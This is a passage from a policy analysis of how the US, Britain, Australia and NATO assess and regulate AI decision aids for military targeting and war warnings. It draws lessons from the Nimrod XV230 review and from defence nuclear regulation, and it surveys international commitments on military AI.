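The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation, security requirements and periods for validating models. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use and design a process for approving uses.

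Outsiders can't easily tell how far this work has got. The Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each of the first four steps, but it does not have to inform the public. The same act created an AI Futures Steering Committee to write policy for evaluating more advanced systems. The Pentagon had to set it up by 1 April, but Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of this by 30 June. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and its report is due on 31 January 2027.

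The timetable is slow compared with how often the software changes. A supplier that releases a new model every three months would release eight between the act's passage and the deadline for the first assessments.

A more serious gap comes from the definition of a major system, which requires at least 500 users in the department each year. Maven qualifies with over 100,000, but a warning aid used by 40 analysts would not, even if their reports went straight to the president. Basumallik and colleagues make the same point about powerful systems that only a few people can use. The number of users is a reasonable guide to how much an office tool matters, but a poor guide to the harm a decision aid could do. Congress could fix this by extending the definition to any system that informs a decision on force, however few people use it.

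The choice of assessors is also a problem, because the team's head, the chief digital and AI officer, is responsible for spreading AI through the department. The current officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets. Congress also made the "rapid development or procurement" of models part of the team's purpose. The required members are mainly information, AI, research and acquisition officials. The secretary may add others, but the act does not require anyone from the operational test office, the legal staff or the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. It also does not list trials with operators among the framework's required contents. A team could therefore follow the act and produce a framework that tests the model without testing whether anyone checks its output.

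Intelligence agencies, which are more likely to use warning software, have separate duties under the same act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists policies for testing publicly available models in classified settings, including for safety and lawfulness. Agencies must also track the performance of the AI they buy or build, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Such records could help assessors find broken data feeds or a rise in false alarms, though they would not show how the software performs in a crisis.

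### The 2027 defence bill

Both chambers of Congress considered stronger rules in 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated bill on 8 December, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had not settled all their differences. The House's version of that text, the House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), keeps an earlier House plan for a register of test facilities and regional test hubs. The AI provisions described next come from committee drafts of May and June. Negotiators can change or drop them, so they indicate what each committee wanted but do not bind the Pentagon.

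**The Senate committee's draft** would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority. According to the Arms Control Association, the text draws mostly on a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also write the senior review in Directive 3000.09 into law.

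Records matter most for decision aids. A means of stopping an autonomous weapon is valuable because the weapon carries on unless someone stops it. But a recommendation does nothing until a person acts on it, so a supplier could claim that an approval button meets the requirement for human intervention. A record of the data behind each target would let a reviewer discover that a label was ten years old. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) also includes sections on sourcing requirements for AI outputs and on whether AI erodes fighters' skills.

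The draft would prohibit using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Benjamin Zala worries that a false AI warning could persuade a president to launch, which the draft's ban would not prevent. On the conduct of war, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the proposals in Congress leave important gaps in the protection of civilians.

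The House Armed Services Committee's draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, covers decision aids more explicitly. Section 1513 would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on force. The section's examples include developing targets and choosing weapons for them. The new policies would have to set requirements for approval, testing, training, override and periodic review. The Pentagon would report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

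This is the closest of the American texts to the ANU proposal. Its weakness is that the Pentagon would decide how strict the requirements are, and the draft calls for rules that are "operationally responsive" and "combat-effective". The department could also keep using existing systems while it wrote the rules. The policy might not cover a warning aid in the White House, because the president's decision to begin a war is not obviously an "operational decision" of the department.

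Section 1501 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents. Service members and contractors could report in good faith without punishment, and a designated official would decide whether each report needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. If it needed a department-wide response, the Pentagon would have to confirm that its fixes were in place before it kept using the system. This requirement comes close to a power to stop a system, but it applies only if the official decides that the incident needs a department-wide response. An unclassified report would go to Congress every year from 2027 to 2031.

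Whether the Minab strike would count as an AI incident is open to argument. One part of the definition covers a system that "causes" unintended harm. If Maven passed on an outdated record exactly as its designers intended, Palantir could say that the database caused the harm. Another part covers a system whose operation could foreseeably have led to significant unintended harm, and a reviewer could apply this to software that recommends targets without checking how old the data is. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the definition to any mistaken strike in which people used an AI output, even if no one has shown that the AI caused it.

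Section 1512, by contrast, aims to make new AI systems available on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The systems would still have to meet existing test requirements, but the chief digital and AI officer would have to measure how long evaluation and deployment take and report to Congress each year on progress towards the 30-day goal. The annual report under section 1501 would give the number of reported vulnerabilities, including those found in testing, but the draft sets no goal for finding them, so officials will probably put more effort into speed.

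### The test office and the Pentagon's strategy

The Pentagon already has an office that could do much of the testing, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 after complaints that the armed services were buying weapons without testing them realistically. It oversees trials under combat-like conditions and reports to Congress and the defense secretary. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff reduced from 94 to 46. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

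The Senate committee's draft would make the same office responsible for ensuring that AI systems work as expected against opponents who adapt. With a third of its former budget and about half its former staff, the office would have to test fewer systems or test each one less. The negotiated bill has a section on the office's deputy directors and annual reports, but better leadership would not replace the lost testers.

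These cuts fit the AI strategy that Hegseth set out in January 2026, which includes the 30-day target for new models and the board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The memo also directs the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". That may be true of a tool that drafts supply orders, but as a general rule it decides the result of a risk assessment before anyone does one. Basumallik and colleagues point out a tension with another part of the 2026 act, which requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security benefits when it sets security rules for contractors. An official who follows the memo would already have decided that comparison in favour of speed.

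### Britain

The British directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies to all AI in defence, so it covers a targeting aid whether or not the aid counts as a weapon. Its requirement for a risk assessment and its ban on uses that carry too much risk also apply to small systems. A British aid with 60 users would need a risk assessment, while an American one would be too small for the assessments that section 1533 requires.

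However, JSP 936 binds only the defence ministry and the armed forces. It covers Defence Intelligence, which is part of the ministry. The prime minister also receives assessments through the Joint Intelligence Committee, which is part of the Cabinet Office and relies on other agencies for much of its secret intelligence. If one of those bodies used AI to estimate whether a hostile state was about to attack, the directive would not apply merely because the estimate might lead to war. The government could close this gap by requiring an equivalent assessment for any AI whose output reaches ministers deciding on force, whichever department runs it.

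People outside the ministry have had little influence over individual systems. The ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel included independent experts, but it could only advise. A House of Lords committee recommended in 2023 that the ministry widen the panel's remit and publish its membership, agendas and minutes. The agendas and minutes would show outsiders whether the panel had discussed decision aids. To check a particular aid, panel members would need security clearances, test results and the right to choose which cases to examine.

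### Australia

Australia has less extensive rules for decision aids, although it funded the research that produced the ANU proposal. The government's policy for the responsible use of AI, which took effect in September 2024, excluded the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies, where aids for decisions on force are most likely to be used.

The defence department's legal review of weapons may cover a targeting aid, but it does not measure every safety risk. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2020 technical report by Kate Devitt and colleagues for the department's science organisation, offered project teams a checklist, a risk matrix and a more detailed assurance plan for higher-risk projects. These tools would help an assessor get started, but the report did not oblige anyone to use them.

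The officials who commented on the ANU proposal did not commit the government to anything, but the defence department could act on it without a new law. It could require an assessment for every aid that informs a decision on force and adapt the checklist and matrix for the purpose. The intelligence agencies would need a matching rule, because most of them do not answer to the department.

### NATO

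In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including reliability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. The following year it set up a Data and AI Review Board, with members from the allied states, to turn the principles into practical standards. The principles are broad enough to cover decision aids, but they do not specify an acceptable error rate, a testing method or an event that requires a new assessment.

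Allies also keep control of their own systems. If a NATO headquarters uses the alliance's version of Maven and a member state supplies the target data, neither can assess the whole system alone. The headquarters can test how its staff use the software, but the member state may be the only one that knows how old its records are. It would be sensible for each ally at least to attach a date and a source to every target it shares, and to tell the others when it corrects a record.

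### How the rules compare

The table compares the rules on the parts of the ANU proposal that matter most for decision aids.

| Rules | Do they cover decision aids? | Who assesses? | Can assessors refuse? | When is a new assessment due? | Who checks from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon | Senior officials | Yes, for autonomous weapons, unless waived | After substantial changes | Congress, through reports and waiver notices |
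| US section 1533 | Yes, but only "major" systems need assessment | Mainly technology and acquisition officials | Not stated, though the team must design an approval process | At intervals the team will set | Congress, through briefings |
| US House draft, section 1513 | Yes, explicitly | The Pentagon decides | The Pentagon decides, and reports restrictions and suspensions | Periodically | Congress, twice a year |
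| British JSP 936 | Yes | Staff and senior officers within defence | Yes | After "material changes" | Parliament, with advice from outside experts |
| Australian weapons review | Only if they count as a means or method of warfare | Mainly lawyers | Yes, on legal grounds | After a material modification | Parliament, through its general powers |
| NATO principles | Yes, in general terms | No fixed assessor | Not over national systems | No fixed trigger | Member governments |

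The weakest part of all these rules is how they choose assessors. They mostly assign the job by rank or office, so it may go to a chief information officer who knows a lot about networks but little about how fatigue affects the way analysts read a screen. A ministry could improve this with little effort by requiring each assessment file to list the assessors, their qualifications and any relevant field, such as human factors, that nobody on the team knew well.

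Several of these rules formally allow officials to refuse a system, but those officials usually also have to deliver the programme or fight the war, so an outright refusal is hard to get. It would help if a system's approval lapsed when its assessment was late, because supporters would then have to act to keep it running, instead of critics having to act to stop it, as is often the case now.

### The cost of delay

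The main objection to more review is that it slows adoption and gives rivals an advantage. If review delays new American software and China's commanders find targets faster as a result, American soldiers may die. Many in Congress share this concern. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists the "lagging pace" of buying new technology among the problems that military operations exposed in 2026. Review can also delay safety improvements, because security fixes change the software just as new features do.

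There is little sign so far that assessment rules have held back Maven, the best-known decision aid. Its users doubled in about eight months of 2026, and NATO said it took only six months to go from stating its requirements to acquiring its own version. These examples may mean that review was quick or, equally, that there was little of it, but they make it hard to argue that existing safeguards have halted adoption.

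Unreliable software also weakens the force that uses it. According to the same Senate statement, US stocks of munitions are too small. If 2 percent of 13,000 recommended targets were wrong and nobody caught the mistakes, a force would waste munitions on 260 targets and might leave the real ones untouched. It would also give its enemies evidence of civilian deaths and its allies a reason to stop sharing intelligence.

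A rough calculation shows when a review prevents more mistakes than the delay causes. Suppose a unit makes 1,000 targeting decisions a month. As in the earlier illustration, 80 are wrong without an aid, 48 with a good aid and careful users, and 173 with a poor aid and hurried users. Delaying a good aid by one month leads to 32 extra mistakes. Fielding a poor aid immediately leads to 93 extra mistakes a month, or 279 if the unit takes three months to notice. If a one-month review always catches poor aids, it prevents more mistakes than it causes when more than about one aid in ten is poor. For a six-month review, the threshold is about four in ten.

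The figures are invented, and no real review catches every poor aid. If the one-month review caught only half of them, nearly one in five aids would have to be poor for the review to be worth the delay. The calculation still supports part of the objection, because a slow review of a good system can lead to deaths. The best time to assess an aid is therefore before a war, when a month's delay affects few real decisions.

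The fear of losing to a rival is a stronger reason to test quickly than to skip testing. An opponent that fields untested software gains an advantage only if the software works, and an American commander gains nothing by responding with an aid that fails in the first city where it is used. No state can count on its rivals fielding software that fails, so ministries need reviews that keep pace with new models. They can store test cases in advance, keep trained operators available for trials and re-test only the parts that an update affects. All of this takes people, so cutting the test office is a poor way to speed up adoption. Commanders who need a working aid would benefit more from shorter waits for testing than from waivers.

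The case for introducing the software quickly is much weaker for decisions on going to war. Governments rarely make such decisions, so a six-month delay usually does little harm, while a single mistake could outweigh all the software's benefits. A rival with faster warning software might react sooner in a crisis, but matching its speed would leave both governments less time to discover that an alarm was false.

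## Independent regulators and international commitments

Defence ministries would mostly be judging their own systems, so Assaad and Williams suggest that states consider setting up an independent regulator. Experts would still do the assessments, and the regulator would check that they had done them properly and that users had applied the mitigations. Assaad and Williams name nuclear regulation as a possible inspiration but don't specify the regulator's powers, its staff or whom it would answer to. Britain's defence ministry already has regulators for its reactors and aircraft, and their history helps to answer these questions.

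### Regulators inside the British defence ministry

The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator oversees Britain's submarine reactors and nuclear weapons. The Ministry of Defence is exempt from some nuclear safety law, but its own policy requires results at least as good as the law would. A separate civil body, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, licenses sites such as Aldermaston, where Britain works on its warheads. Under its *Letter of Understanding* (2026), the civil regulator oversees weapons work until nuclear material comes close to explosives. The defence regulator covers the safety of the weapon itself throughout its life. Operators commissioning a submarine reactor also need the defence regulator's permission to pass certain stages, called hold points.

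The nuclear regulator is one of eight in the ministry's Defence Safety Authority, whose *DSA 01.3 Enforcement* (2025) sets out the powers they share. A regulator can require corrective action, or issue an improvement notice if a fault is serious or widespread. It can prohibit an activity it considers too risky, and an inspector who sees an immediate danger to life can stop work with a spoken order. Both of these last two powers can be used even if no rule has been broken. That would be valuable for AI, because nobody can write a rule against every fault in advance. People can appeal against a notice, but they normally have to stop the activity in the meantime.

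An authorised commander may carry on despite a prohibition if there is an "operational imperative", meaning that the commander judges the operational benefit to outweigh the remaining risk. In a war, a commander could claim such an imperative for almost any targeting aid.

None of the eight regulators is responsible for AI specifically. The authority can write rules where the law leaves a gap, so the ministry might be able to add an AI regulator without new legislation. But the authority's remit is health, safety and environmental protection, which does not clearly cover a mistaken strike on a foreign school.

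### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe, in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The danger came from design decisions made decades earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

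The aircraft had a safety case, finished about 18 months before the fire. The review found that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems and the ministry's project team drew up the safety case, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Having an independent adviser therefore did not guarantee that anyone would catch the mistakes.

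Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the Nimrod safety case had left 40 percent of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed Nimrod XV230. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

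The people involved widely assumed that the RAF's Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. An extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* describes how this assumption turned the safety case into a "tickbox" exercise. People could easily make the same assumption about a popular decision aid after a year or two without a known disaster. They would have even less evidence for it, because mistaken strikes are easier to miss than air crashes.

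Haddon-Cave called the wider problem "paper safety". Consultants wrote long documents in back offices, giving trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and the documents then went unused. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound. Witnesses had made similar complaints at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where one said that audits "tended to chase paper trails".

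A regulator that only checked files for signatures would repeat this mistake. An inspector could learn more by asking a randomly chosen night-shift analyst what the software does not check. If the analyst doesn't know, the written account of roles isn't working, however good it is. The same question might have exposed the misunderstanding about Maven before the Minab strike.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would start by looking for danger instead of assuming safety. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. This is good advice for decision aids, although a ministry that buys a commercial model will still need evidence from the supplier. His recommendation that the regulator own each risk case and help draft it fits the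 ANU proposal less well, because the regulator would then be checking its own work. For a decision aid, the assessors and users should write the case and the regulator should look for flaws in it.

### What became of the Military Aviation Authority

In December 2009, the ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The most important was to create a single regulator for military flying. The Military Aviation Authority opened on 1 April 2010 under a three-star air marshal who reported to the ministry's top civil servant. It writes the rules for air safety, certifies new aircraft and audits the units that fly them. Engineers with safety duties can contact it without going through their commanders.

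Two years later, the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* judged many of the recommendations complete and found that people in the services recognised the new authority's independence. But the authority had never been fully staffed. Its incident database was working, though the team responsible had been too busy with other tasks to make full use of the reports. The many new rules had also created a "bow wave" of work for the people who had to follow them. The findings are evidence that the ministry built a real regulator, but they don't establish how much safer flying became.

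The Military Aviation Authority says it is now part of the Defence Safety Authority and is led by a two-star director. There may be good reasons to put all the safety regulators in one organisation, but a regulator can lose its senior head and its close access to the ministry's leaders in an ordinary reorganisation unless a law protects both.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Aircraft and reactors change slowly. If a supplier released a new AI model every three months, it would release about 15 in the time it took to write the Nimrod safety case. Even in aviation, guidance on AI goes out of date quickly. In February 2024 the Military Aviation Authority issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), which covered software with a "direct influence" on an aircraft's flight path. Twenty months later the authority replaced it with *Use of Artificial Intelligence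 within Systems and Equipment* (2025), which dropped the word "direct" and so covers more software. Both notices concern air safety, not targeting.

A regulator of decision aids couldn't examine every version from scratch, so it could approve the ministry's procedure for testing updates. It could then visit units without warning to check whether the version they were using had been tested under that procedure.

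The lack of accident statistics is a weaker objection than it seems. Nuclear regulators can't wait for enough meltdowns or accidental detonations to calculate a rate, as air forces do with crashes per flying hour, so they have to rely on analysing designs, investigating small faults and controlling each stage of a system's introduction. This makes nuclear regulation a fairly good model for warning software, which also has too few real tests. The regulator could set three hold points: before the software receives live data, before analysts see its estimates, and before those estimates reach the head of government. To pass the second, the ministry might have to run the software for a year with its outputs sealed and show how many false alarms it raised.

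Military decision aids are harder to regulate than nuclear reactors, whose coolant follows the laws of physics, because an enemy adapts and may find a new weakness the week after an inspection. Approvals for decision aids therefore have to expire sooner, and the regulator needs staff who attack systems professionally as well as auditors.

Military aviation and targeting aids also differ in who gets hurt. Haddon-Cave quotes an air force commander who said that air and ground crews know most about their aircraft and have "the greatest personal interest" in safety. Analysts who use a targeting aid may know a lot about it, but its mistakes mostly kill people in another country, who can't file a report in the ministry's database. A regulator would therefore have to collect evidence from outside the armed forces, for example from Amnesty International, which studied the Minab strike.

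Domestic commercial suppliers are less of an obstacle. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can inspect companies whose equipment affects nuclear safety on a licensed site, and a law could give a regulator the same power over AI developers. If a foreign developer refused to cooperate, the regulator could forbid the ministry to use its product, but that threat would be effective only if the ministry had an alternative.

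### What the regulator would need

| | What the British models have | What decision aids would require |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Notices that can stop an activity, with an exception for operations | The same notices, access to logs and night shifts without warning, and a report within a day whenever a commander overrides a notice |
| Clearances | Authority over the safety of secret weapon designs | Access to the data behind target lists and warnings, and the right to choose which cases to examine |
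| Budget | For the aviation regulator, a share of the ministry's ordinary budget | Several years' funding that the inspected programmes can't cut |
| Reporting line | Up through the ministry to the defence secretary | The same, plus a committee of parliament that can see secret material |

Haddon-Cave asked for a ring-fenced budget for the aviation regulator, but the ministry agreed only "in principle" and left the regulator to compete for money in the usual planning rounds. A ring-fenced budget matters most when a regulator has just made an important programme look bad.

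Where a regulator should report depends on the decisions the software supports. A regulator inside the defence ministry could probably supervise targeting aids if it had strong support from ministers. It could hardly supervise warning software used by the head of government, which draws on data from intelligence agencies that the ministry doesn't control. A regulator for that software should have its own law and sit outside every department that runs or uses the software. Even then, it couldn't stop a frightened leader from consulting the software, so it would do most of its work earlier, by refusing to let unproven systems be connected to the leader's briefings.

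The staff need not be large. The ministry in the earlier illustration, which assessed 40 decision aids twice a year, would produce 80 files. If two inspectors spend two weeks on each file, including visits, the work takes 320 weeks a year, or about seven full-time inspectors. Repeating one assessment in ten from scratch would take four or five more. These figures are invented, but at this scale the cost would be a small fraction of what a ministry spends on the systems.

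Finding those dozen people would be harder than paying for them. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator's *DNSR Annual Report 2013 14* listed the supply of qualified staff as a key challenge in a year when more than 60 inspections were planned. A recent advertisement for the regulator's head, Jobsgopublic's *Head of Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator*, offered £117,800 a year, and leading AI companies pay experienced engineers several times as much. Britain's two nuclear regulators ease their shortage by lending each other staff, and an AI regulator could exchange staff with civilian AI safety institutes in the same way.

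### Secrecy and capture

One objection is that a regulator would spread secrets or would never see them. The regulation of nuclear weapons is a good answer to the first worry, because a regulator oversees the design of warheads even though few things are more secret. The arrangement between Britain's civil and defence regulators also suggests how to limit who sees what. The civil regulator doesn't try to influence the weapon's design, and when it needs to know something about the design, it can ask the defence regulator for a written assurance on that point. A security-cleared inspector could similarly confirm to a parliamentary committee that a targeting aid had passed its tests in cities, without revealing which cities or how the sensors work. The committee would have to trust the inspector, but it would know whom to question if the assurance turned out to be wrong.

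Intelligence agencies can also work under outside inspection. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent official with access to the agencies' secrets, has already reported on their use of AI. Sarah Logan, in Erskine's collection, notes that the Inspector-General found many agencies had been active in setting up AI governance boards. Logan wants the agencies to pay more attention to accuracy, and suggests a shared site where they could test tools before buying them. An AI regulator could run that site.

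The more serious objection is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve those it is meant to control. Military inspectors often come from the units they inspect and may return to them. Some will hope for a job with a supplier. Lending staff between organisations relieves shortages but strengthens these ties. The regulated activity can also seem too important to stop. The Office for Nuclear Regulation acknowledges that Britain's priority of always keeping a nuclear-armed submarine at sea contributes to constraints on how it regulates defence sites. A government at war could likewise consider its targeting software too important to stop using.

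No rule removes this pressure, but some make it visible. The regulator could publish how many systems it inspected, how many notices it issued and how many of its notices commanders overrode. If five years of inspections produced no refusals, parliament would have reason to ask questions, though the record would not prove capture. Inspectors could also have to wait before joining a company they had inspected. Britain has an outside panel audit its aviation regulator, which is worth copying because the panel reported the staff shortage when the regulator was only two years old.

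### What states have agreed

No international agreement creates such a regulator or requires the assessments it would check. The closest texts are political commitments. General Assembly resolution 79/239 affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, and the ANU researchers wrote their recommendations in response to it. The UN Secretary-General collected states' views in 2025, and in December of that year a follow-up resolution arranged informal talks in Geneva for 2026.

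The Netherlands and South Korea, which led the 2024 resolution, also started the conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first took place in The Hague in February 2023, with over 2,000 participants from 100 countries. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a session there on decision aids. Neil Davison of the ICRC told the session that people need to test a system and understand its limits before they can challenge its outputs, and asked whether the law of war in effect limits how fast such decisions can be made. Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales pointed out that when software detects objects in satellite images, people further along the chain can catch its errors, but far fewer people are in a position to do so when software selects actions.

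The United States launched a separate Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the same conference and revised it later that year. None of the texts in the table is legally binding.

| Text | Support | Does it cover decision aids? | Testing or risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the US and China | Yes, in general terms | Warns against adopting AI without enough research, testing and assurance |
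| US-led declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | Yes, as a military AI capability | Rigorous testing for defined uses throughout a system's life |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the US but not China | Yes, by name | Lists testing protocols and national oversight as measures to discuss |
| UN resolution 79/239, 2024 | About 160 states, with Russia and North Korea against | Yes, in general terms | No specific duty |
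| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the US or China | Yes, in general terms | Stresses risk assessments, robust testing and training |

The US-led declaration comes closest to the ANU proposal. Its supporters promise senior oversight of high-consequence uses, training that reduces automation bias, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promise to monitor systems that keep learning, so that safety features don't degrade. But the declaration doesn't require independent assessors or set a trigger for re-assessment, and nobody checks whether its supporters comply. Even in the United States, the Pentagon's board can waive many testing requirements.

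Like the 2024 US framework, the Seoul text could apply to warning systems, because its call for human control and involvement covers actions critical to "informing" as well as executing decisions on nuclear weapons. A government could still claim to comply by putting one hurried analyst between the software and the leader.

By 2026, the REAIM text that put the most weight on risk assessment had the fewest supporters, and the two countries with the most advanced AI were not among them. Support may have fallen more because of a change of government in Washington than because of the text's wording. Either way, these commitments do little to restrain the states whose software matters most. But an official in a country that signed can still cite its public commitment when the people running a programme want to skip a test.

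*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, records broad support for separate work on autonomous weapons, but an agreement limited to those weapons would not cover decision-support software like Maven.

### What allies and rivals could share

Allies can exchange safety information without a global treaty. Britain's defence nuclear regulator already has formal arrangements to work with its Australian and French counterparts. Ashley Deeks has proposed joint testing for the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

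Shared test results would be most useful when allies buy the same model. If five countries each ran 300 trials without an error, pooling the results would lower the upper bound on the error rate from about 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. This works only if all five test the same version with the same settings in similar conditions, and don't reuse one another's test images.

Incident reports may be worth more, because they are easier to share and don't require identical systems. Suppose one kind of near miss happens in each of the five countries about once every five years. A country on its own would wait five years, on average, to learn of it, but the group would see one about every year. A useful report could fit on one page. It could give the model version, the conditions, the error and who noticed it, and leave out the target and the intelligence source. Allies should send it within days.

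Allies may hesitate to share reports about these systems because a report can embarrass a government, serve as evidence in court or, if it leaks, reveal a weakness to an enemy. They could agree to use reports only for safety and send them through regulators instead of commanders, but a government that fears a war crimes case will probably still hold some back. Test cases also need protection, because a supplier that obtained them could train its model to pass them.

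Rivals can share much less, because telling an opponent where a warning system fails would invite an attack on that weakness. Benjamin Zala, in Erskine's collection, recommends informal steps such as regular talks about dangers and red lines, exchanges of information, and unilateral moratoriums. Luba Zatsepina adds joint research on AI safety among nuclear states. Advance notice of large exercises would be especially practical, since these exercises can set off false alarms.

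A binding 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent for part of this. It required each country to notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if something interfered with those systems, in a way that could risk nuclear war. Governments could extend that duty to unexplained alarms from AI. Asking the other side about an alarm is safer than acting on it, though each side would still have to decide whether to believe the other's message.
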